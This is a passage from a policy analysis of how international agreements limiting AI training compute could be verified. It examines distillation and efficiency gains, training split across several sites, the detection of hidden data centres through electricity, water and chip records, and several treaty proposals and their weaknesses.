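Distillation saves less compute when the goal is a broad set of abilities. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates the saving at several-fold, and probably less than tenfold, but describes the evidence as patchy. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed others of its size after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used. Savings on a single skill can be far larger. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, some reached scores on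 a mathematics test that would otherwise have required orders of magnitude more pre-training compute.

Small student models are much less capable than their teacher, though. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

Distillation has no yearly rate, because it reduces the compute needed to catch up with a model that already exists. A violator has plenty of existing models to use as teachers. Since January 2026, the best models with downloadable parameters have been about four months behind the best closed ones, by Epoch AI's measure. But a violator who wants to surpass every existing model has no stronger teacher, and an agreement that stopped the leading models from improving would also stop better teachers from appearing. Some estimates of software progress already include gains from distillation,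 so multiplying them by a separate estimate of those gains would count part of the saving twice.

### What the 13-fold fall in cost measures

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

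Electricity is a small part of such a price. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 30 cents would buy 3 kilowatt-hours, enough to run an H100 and its share of the building for about two hours. One exam question should need far less. The rest of the price pays for chips, staff, research and profit, all of which can fall without any change in energy use. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023.

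The timing also suggests that competition affects prices. Prices fall at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. There is no reason to expect the energy used per answer to follow that pattern.

The 13-fold figure also covers inference only. Developers can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer, which increases the electricity used for training. A verifier who applied the 13-fold rate to a training run would expect its power use to fall from 100 megawatts to 10 in under 11 months, although the rate reflects changes that have little to do with how much electricity the site uses.

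### From 100 megawatts to 10

Suppose a training run today needs 100 megawatts for 90 days. On H100s, that is 216 gigawatt-hours and about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If hardware efficiency improves by a factor *h* each year and the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor *a*, the power falls by *h* × *a* each year:

**years until 10 MW is enough = log(10) ÷ log(*h* × *a*)**

The last column of the table assumes the violator lets the run take a full year, which cuts the power by another factor of four.

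| Hardware gain per year (*h*) | Fall in compute per year (*a*) | Years until a 90-day run fits in 10 MW | Years until a one-year run fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | None | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| 1.4 | 2 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 1.4 | 3 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.4 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 1.4 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| None | 3 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| None | 10 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The first row is for a fixed number of FLOP, so it applies to an agreement that limits only the amount of computation. Under such an agreement, better chips take almost seven years to bring a 90-day run of 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP down to 10 megawatts. If the agreement instead limits what a model can do, the time is more likely between one and two years. In the threefold case, the same capability would by then take only 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below California's threshold.

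New chips make little difference to these dates. At threefold software progress, a violator limited to today's chips would wait only half a year longer. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers would bring the date forward by about six weeks. A threefold saving from distillation would bring it forward by nine months, if a suitable teacher model exists and the threefold rate of software progress does not already include the saving.

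Training for longer doesn't always help a violator finish sooner. With new hardware and threefold progress in training efficiency, the one-year run would finish about two and a half months before the 90-day run. With tenfold progress, it would finish almost three months after the 90-day run, because the violator would do better to wait for more efficient methods.

Gas centrifuges reduced the electricity needed for uranium enrichment by a factor of 40 to 60. If software efficiency triples each year and hardware efficiency improves by 40% a year, the electricity needed to reach a given AI capability would fall by the same factor in less than three years. But researchers measured these rates while companies were free to use more and more compute for experiments. Epoch AI reports that AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments, so a limit that also restricted large experiments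 would probably slow software progress, though nobody knows by how much.

### Training across several sites

A violator who needs 100 megawatts could also spread the chips over ten sites of 10 megawatts each. The main obstacle is that the chips have to combine their corrections to the parameters at every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one set of corrections in 16-bit numbers is 200 gigabytes. If a step lasts two seconds, each site has to send at least 800 gigabits per second, hundreds of times what an ordinary business internet line carries.

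Large companies get around this with dedicated fiber links. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers in 2023, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Neither has published how much efficiency it lost. These runs used large sites with excellent connections, so they are weak evidence on whether small, poorly connected sites would work.

Low-communication methods reduce the need for such links. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites merge their results. In tests that Google DeepMind published in 2023, using eight groups of chips and models with up to 400 million parameters, a method called DiLoCo matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication. With one exchange every 500 steps, the 100-billion-parameter model would need about 1.6 gigabits per second. Each site still needs enough chips to hold the whole model, and those chips have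 to exchange data constantly.

Some developers have used such methods over the ordinary internet. In November 2024 the startup Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, or 6 × 10²² FLOP. The chips spent about 83% of the time computing when they were on three continents, compared with 96% when all were in the United States. Covenant-72B, which its developers presented in March 2026 as the largest run of its kind, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute and about half of the strictest proposed limit. Others may have completed larger runs since then.

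If chips compute for 83% of the time and wait for data the rest, the run takes about 20% longer. The model may also learn less from each operation, because its copies diverge when they are merged infrequently. Public tests of this effect cover models much smaller than the leading ones.

The volunteer runs were small mainly because few people contributed chips, a problem a government would not have. Ten sites with 10,000 H100s each could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, even if they lost 17% of the time. It is uncertain whether the methods work as well at that scale, but a verifier would be unwise to assume that they don't.

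Splitting a training run across sites keeps each one below 100 megawatts, so a search for very large sites finds nothing, but it weakens other signals less. Total electricity use stays about the same or rises slightly, and just as many chips are missing from a register. The chips at each site still work in step, so a power meter could still pick up the rhythm of training.

Splitting a training run across sites also creates a new signal. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a run's distinctive network traffic normally stays inside the building, where outsiders can't observe it. With several sites, some of that traffic has to travel between them. In the example, each site would send about 17 terabytes a day. That is a lot for a warehouse but ordinary for a data center, so this signal would help most at declared sites, where an agreement could require network meters.

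### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten define a policy's "enforcement breaking point" as the FLOP threshold, or an equivalent measure such as the size of a site, at which the policy stops working as compute requirements fall. A policy with a high breaking point works only while dangerous models need a lot of compute.

One paper finds no clear point at which checking declared sites or tracking new chips stops working as the threshold falls. Whether the threshold is high or low, an inspector can check each known chip and, as a last resort, have it switched off. Verification costs more at lower thresholds because more companies and countries are able to break the agreement.

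The search for hidden sites would fail once sites became small enough, and the agreement would reach that point first. Smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings and have fewer staff who could reveal them. Other detection methods don't help much. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise from cooling equipment have to be placed near a suspected building, so they can confirm a site but can't be used to search a whole country for one.

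A site that nobody is hiding can go undetected if it is smaller than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If the site is deliberately concealed, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that one of up to 100,000 could go undetected, although they think hiding one that large would be difficult. This range is a judgment rather than a measurement, and they say it is highly uncertain.

At 40% utilization, such sites could perform between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. All of them would exceed the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by a factor of 30 to 300, and the largest would also exceed the thresholds in the EU and California laws. None could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in that time, but the largest hidden site would reach it in less than ten months.

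Software progress lets the same hidden site train more capable models over time. Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, roughly 16 times what 10,000 H100s can do in 90 days. If software efficiency triples each year, a site of that size could train an equivalent model from early 2028. If it improves tenfold each year, the site could already have started training one this autumn.

Even if chip tracking limits hidden sites to chips made before the agreement, smaller and smaller collections of those chips become a concern as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Koopmanschap and Barten still don't recommend putting most research into detection, because progress there may be harder than on the other two tasks.

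### How much a small hidden run would gain

One reason for optimism is that companies have so far responded to efficiency gains with larger training runs at larger sites, which are easier to detect. The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and the power capacity of the largest data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, 15 times the upper end of Koopmanschap and Barten's range.

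Efficiency gains also help everyone, so they give a violator no advantage over rivals who use the same methods with far more chips. Epoch AI considered better algorithms, copying and distillation, and concluded that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't fully make up the difference. A government would therefore struggle to overtake the leading models from a hidden site of 100,000 H100s while its rivals trained freely on a million.

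But rivals who keep to an agreement limit their own training. If the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s can use 30 times as much compute in 90 days as the largest lawful run. A stricter limit increases the lead that a small violation can bring. The growth of the largest runs is therefore a better argument for detecting violations of a loose limit than for detecting violations of a strict one.

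How much a violation matters also depends on the purpose of the limit. A violator that reaches last year's capability gains little if the limit is meant to preserve a balance between rivals, but that capability may be all it needs if the limit is meant to keep everyone away from something specific, such as substantial help with making biological weapons. Ho argues that if software progress is fast enough, novices would be able to train such models themselves soon after leading models can help them develop these weapons.

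Governments could respond by lowering the threshold as methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to 10²⁴ in about two years, or in one year if they improve tenfold. This would work reasonably well for declared sites and tracked chips, but it would not help find hidden ones, since a 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only about 325 H100s and less than half a megawatt. Lower thresholds would also restrict more universities and small companies. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying whether restrictions on AI research could slow the fall in compute requirements, which would let thresholds fall more slowly, but they don't estimate the effect.

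Spreading a violation over many sites also gives more people a chance to reveal it, since every site needs technicians, electricians, a landlord and suppliers. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs are simple enough to start with little preparation, but they can't say how well such programs would work, because that depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are.

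Splitting a training run across more sites does little to help a violator avoid discovery unless the chance of discovering each site falls faster than its size. Suppose each of ten 10-megawatt sites has a 10% chance of discovery, independent of the others. The chance of at least one discovery is then 65%. If the violator instead uses a hundred 1-megawatt sites, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one discovery is still 63%. Satellite searches and electricity records probably do become less effective faster than sites shrink, because the signs of a data center fade quickly below 10 megawatts. Splitting may not reduce the risk from human sources as much, since even a small site needs someone to install and repair the servers, and one supplier who talks could expose several sites at once.

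## Which kinds of limit the combined signals could verify

Splitting a training run among small sites weakens some signals much more than others, so a verifier will want to combine several kinds of evidence. Four detailed plans for doing so appeared between July 2025 and July 2026, and all give more weight to chips than to electricity or heat.

### What four proposals add to the physical signals

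The Oxford Martin report *Verification for International AI Governance* gives electricity the smallest role. Harack and colleagues think satellite images and intelligence work can show the "broad shape" of a rival's computing and power infrastructure, but not what the computers are doing. Even an inspector standing next to a running server would learn almost nothing about its work. They therefore propose adding verification devices inside data centers, and a separate data center that both sides have inspected and trust to analyse the evidence without leaking it. They judge that rules on data center computing cannot be verified today.

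The report reaches this view partly because Harack and colleagues chose to assume that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss and that algorithms may improve quickly. Electricity and heat are least useful under those conditions, so a plan that works under them can't depend on either.

Baker and colleagues give power meters a larger role in their proposal, which has six layers of verification. In one layer, meters and other sensors measure how much computing a site could have done, and trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work to check whether that work accounts for the measured total. A second layer uses security features built into the chips, and a third uses taps on the cables between them. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

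Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent" and argue that any one of them, fully built, could verify compliance alone. That seems too optimistic for hidden sites. Inspectors can attach sensors and taps only to chips they have found, and they need some contact with a chip to read its security records. All three hardware layers therefore fail at a site missing from the register, where only the human layers still work.

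*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies most on inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and list its chips by serial number. They would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until someone certified its destruction, so unrecorded retirements would no longer leave a gap in the chip balance.

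Electricity monitoring only helps to find the chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that sites above 100,000 are hard to hide. But their draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which need only a few hundred chips. It therefore places American and Chinese inspectors inside declared facilities, where both must approve in writing any run above 10²² FLOP. It also restricts research on more efficient training, because otherwise ever smaller clusters would need monitoring.

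The fourth proposal is Plan A, which AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends and presents as a scenario. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Plan A's main addition is that companies would publish all their AI research, so that other governments could understand what they were checking.

Plan A would also limit the network connections inside data centers. Ordinary training of a trillion-parameter model requires racks of chips to exchange about a terabyte of corrections at every step, even with 8-bit numbers. At 10 megabytes per second, one exchange would take about 28 hours. Answering users in text needs only a few megabytes per second per rack, so such a limit would barely affect it. Training methods that communicate less would reduce the slowdown, perhaps to tenfold, but nobody has tested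 them on a leading model under such a limit.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya expects that knowing a model's total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to catch covert AI development. If so, electricity use is even less adequate, since it gives only a rough estimate of the total.

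### Comparing chips, power, heat and declared work

Physical signals are more useful when a verifier checks them against each other. The installed chips set a maximum for the power a site can draw. From the power drawn, the verifier can predict how much heat the cooling system removes, and the declared work should account for the energy used. If one figure doesn't fit the others, the verifier knows what to ask about.

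Two imaginary sites, both with evaporative cooling, each declare that 20,000 H100s performed 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. The predictions come from the H100 example and from the 1.5 to 2 cubic metres of water that evaporative cooling needs per megawatt-hour.

| Check | Prediction | First site | Second site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average power, from the chips | About 28 MW, and around 30 MW at peak | 27 MW | 27 MW |
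| Energy in 90 days, from the declared work | 58 GWh | 58 GWh | 58 GWh |
| Water per day, from the metered power | 970 to 1,300 m³ | 1,150 m³ | 2,000 m³ |

At the first site, all the signals agree, which makes a large amount of extra hardware unlikely, but the checks are loose. Cooling with 1,150 cubic metres of water a day could remove up to 32 megawatts of heat, so the site could be using 5 megawatts more than the electricity meter records, enough for about 3,500 H100s. The agreement is also weak evidence against hidden work on the declared chips. If the A100 measurements are applied to this site, about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP could go undetected with a power reading alone, and 9 × 10²⁴ in the best case with re-running.

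At the second site, 2,000 cubic metres of water implies 42 to 56 megawatts of heat. The meter shows only 27, so at least 15 megawatts seem to come from another source. That would power about 10,500 more H100s, which could perform 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

The extra water use might have an innocent explanation. A pipe could be leaking, the local water could be so hard that the operator has to drain more of it, or the towers could also be cooling ordinary computers on a separate power supply. The verifier can start with the easiest check, measuring how much water goes down the drain. If that doesn't explain the gap, inspectors should look first for a second power supply, because the declared chips and work already match the electricity meter. Gas deliveries would show whether the site generates its own power, and inspectors could then trace the cables and count the servers.

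Neither the electricity bill nor the water bill would have been enough on its own to detect the problem at the second site, because the electricity bill looked normal and there was no way to tell from the water bill alone how much water was too much.

### How much a second signal improves detection

A verifier searching for hidden sites might use both electricity records and satellite images of cooling equipment. Suppose the verifier could find 70% of hidden sites with either source alone. If the errors in the two sources are independent, the verifier would miss only 9% of sites using both (0.3 × 0.3) and find the other 91%.

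The errors are unlikely to be independent, because an operator who conceals a site will try to hide its power and its heat together. Suppose a quarter of violators do this, and that each signal then finds only 10% of their sites but 90% of the others. Each signal still finds 70% on average:

**0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%**

But together they now miss 21%:

**0.75 × (0.1 × 0.1) + 0.25 × (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.21**

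The second signal raises detection from 70% to 79%, less than half the gain it brought before. A government that breaks a treaty on purpose would probably conceal every site, and detection would then be 10% with one signal and 19% with two.

The last column of the table adds a whistleblower program with a 30% chance of exposing a site, whether or not the operator has concealed the site's power and heat.

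| Who conceals their sites | One signal | Two signals | Two signals and a whistleblower program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and errors are independent | 70% | 91% | 94% |
| A quarter of violators | 70% | 79% | 85% |
| Every violator | 10% | 19% | 43% |

All the percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact values. If all violators conceal their sites, a third physical signal with the same weakness would raise detection from 19% to 27%, while the whistleblower program would raise it to 43%, even though it is a mediocre source on its own. This is the best argument for the human layers that Baker and colleagues propose. But a government that can frighten its technicians into silence will weaken whistleblower programs and staff interviews together.

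Two signals can also raise false alarms for the same reason. A cold store, for example, runs its cooling all night and so draws steady power, which could set off both alarms. If each signal wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 lawful sites and the errors are independent, only two or three sites will be flagged by both. But if both signals flag the same 50 sites, requiring two signals before sending an inspector saves no visits.

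Detection can deter a violator without being certain. Cankaya applies a standard result from cryptography, that cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. The loss must be more than five times the expected gain if the chance of detection is 19%, and a little over twice the gain if it is 43%. Even a 43% chance may not deter a government that expects a forbidden model to give it decisive military power.

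### Shutdowns, caps and training bans

The table below applies the combined signals to the three kinds of limit. It uses the highest and lowest thresholds at which the proposals prohibit training, 10²⁷ and 10²⁴ FLOP. "Cap" means a limit on how many chips an operator may power. "Training ban" means a ban on training above the threshold, with inference unrestricted. The training ban rows also cover a cap on the size of each training run, because the verifier has to separate training from other work in both cases.

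The figures for declared sites extend the A100 measurements to H100s. Unless otherwise noted in the table, they cover 90 days at the 100-megawatt example site.

| Limit | Threshold (FLOP) | Can the verifier check declared sites? | Can the verifier find undeclared sites? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 10²⁷ | Yes. One site meter is enough, because the site should draw almost nothing. | Probably, unless the operator conceals them. A 90-day run needs 46 to 455 MW, and AI chips have few lawful buyers. |
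| Shutdown | 10²⁴ | Yes, with rack meters or inspectors. Lighting and security alone use enough electricity to mask a run this small. | No. About 325 H100s draw less than half a megawatt. |
| Cap on powered chips | 10²⁷ | Yes at most sites. With a tenth of its chips on, the example site could hide at most 6.4 × 10²⁵. | Probably, unless the operator conceals them, though chip purchases stand out less. |
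| Cap on powered chips | 10²⁴ | No. The same 6.4 × 10²⁵ is 64 times the limit. | No, for the same reason as in a shutdown. |
| Training ban | 10²⁷ | At smaller sites. Those with fewer than about 28,000 H100s could not hide such a run within a year. Larger ones need re-running. | As for the cap. |
| Training ban | 10²⁴ | No. Even the best case with re-running leaves 3.2 × 10²⁵. | No, for the same reason as in a shutdown. |

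The kind of limit matters a great deal at declared sites because it determines how much lawful electricity use could mask hidden work. At undeclared sites, the threshold matters far more than the kind of limit, since a violator there would be ignoring the rules whichever kind applied. A shutdown would still help a little with finding undeclared sites, because nobody would have a good reason to buy new AI chips or hire people to run them.

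A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP falls between the two. A 90-day run of that size on H100s at one site should be visible, but on Rubins with 8-bit numbers it would draw slightly less power than the smallest sites that open satellite searches have reliably found. A treaty with this threshold could therefore be verifiable when governments sign it but become much harder to verify after one new generation of chips.

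"No" in the table means electricity, heat and existing chip records can't verify the limit. Inspectors inside a declared building might still be able to, as the draft by Scher and colleagues assumes. Pattern detectors might help separate training from inference, but nobody has tried them in a working data center. For undeclared sites at 10²⁴ FLOP, the verifier would need a nearly perfect list of chips or an informant.

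This suggests starting with the limit that is easiest to check. After a shutdown, better verification tools "would let data centers turn back on", as David (in Somerville) puts it. Governments could reopen sites one at a time as they installed devices that both sides accepted. The drawback is the loss of AI services in the meantime, perhaps for years. Scher and colleagues suggest the opposite order, beginning with transparency measures and building up to the full restrictions. That is politically easier, but the early stages would offer little protection against a government that cheats.

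*Plan A*, Larsen's (2026) list of open questions about the AI Futures Project's proposal, considers a version that would limit AI mainly by restricting compute. Larsen, who co-wrote the proposal, expects this version to be easier to enforce. It would also address the criticism that Plan A lets governments and companies accumulate huge numbers of chips, which they could quickly use for dangerous research if the deal collapsed. Larsen's best guess is that with a tenth of the compute, a period of very rapid AI progress would run six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. Even an imperfectly verified cap could therefore delay progress considerably. Larsen adds that the team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains very uncertain about them.

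### Military sites and utility records

A verifier looking for hidden data centers would want a list of every customer with a large, steady electrical load. That list would also include command centers, weapons plants and intelligence agencies. The CIA's study of the Urals grid showed how much a rival can learn from such information, and few governments would hand over the records of their whole grid.

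None of the four proposals depends on the combined signals to find smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues leave most of that search to each country's own authorities, who already have the legal power to demand sales and financial records, with international inspectors overseeing them. This keeps sensitive records within the country, but it also means that the government with the most to hide would search its own territory. Challenge inspections and foreign intelligence are supposed to compensate for that.

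Separating AI computing from other computing and from sensitive sites would reduce the exposure. The Oxford Martin report recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, and the draft agreement asks governments not to house AI chips alongside unrelated computers. An inspector could then visit an AI site without seeing a military one. Separation would also make meter readings easier to interpret, because a meter at a building full of AI chips would record little else. It would not help where the military itself uses AI. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and they describe the conflict between proving compliance and staying secure as the central political problem for some agreements.

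### Trade secrets

Trade secrets are at risk mainly from the methods that work better than measuring total electricity and water use. Re-running declared work exposes a company's code and model parameters, and tapping a network cable exposes customers' data.

Scher and colleagues would let inspectors read training code and data under supervision, log everything they open, and forbid them to take any storage device or data out of the building. These rules would stop an inspector from copying a model, which can fill terabytes, but not from remembering a training method.

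Cankaya's design avoids showing the verifier anything confidential. Taps record all the traffic, but the recordings never leave the site. The verifier receives only digital fingerprints, which reveal nothing about the content but would expose any later change to it. The verifier then picks a few recordings at random, and a sealed computer on site checks them and gives an answer in a form both sides agreed in advance. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 20,000 H100s, at the price of about $31,000 each that Scher and colleagues use, 1% would be around $6 million. That would be cheap, but the system has not been built, and Cankaya asks security experts to find faults in the draft design.

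Under Plan A, companies would have no research secrets left to protect, because they would have published them. This would make inspections much easier to accept, but companies would first have to give up methods they have spent billions of dollars developing. They would still have to protect the models themselves. Larsen acknowledges that the scenario depends on governments eventually agreeing about whether anyone can steal a model.

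### Who decides that an anomaly is a violation

A leaking pipe or a secret cluster could explain the second site's missing 15 megawatts. Cankaya points out that the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every technical fault as a breach, but the checks won't deter anyone if a violator can pass off every anomaly as a fault. The two sides therefore need to test the equipment beforehand to learn what its ordinary faults look like. They also need to agree on a series of steps, which nobody has written yet, that each reveal more than the last and end in a finding of either error or deliberate cheating.

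Some rules would make the decision easier. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, governments would assume that any unauthorised development beyond the limits was aimed at superintelligence, so the verifier would not have to prove what the operator intended.

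Critics consider this the weakest part of Plan A. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how to make computing visible but includes no procedures for making decisions. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the parties would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes, and believe that the other side wasn't using inspections to spy. Friedman also points out that the plan aims to cover about 99% of the world's AI compute, although according to the project's own assessment, work on several essential systems hasn't started or is behind schedule.

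The draft agreement's decision procedure gives a great deal of control to the United States and China, the two countries most likely to be suspected of violations. They are the initial members of the Executive Council, which approves challenge inspections and needs consensus for "proactive" decisions. If approving an inspection counts as proactive, either government could block a visit to its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by having the United States and China each run their own verification, so that neither has to wait for the other to agree on what the evidence means. A government that found a violation could then act on it alone, although it might have to reveal its sources to convince anyone else.
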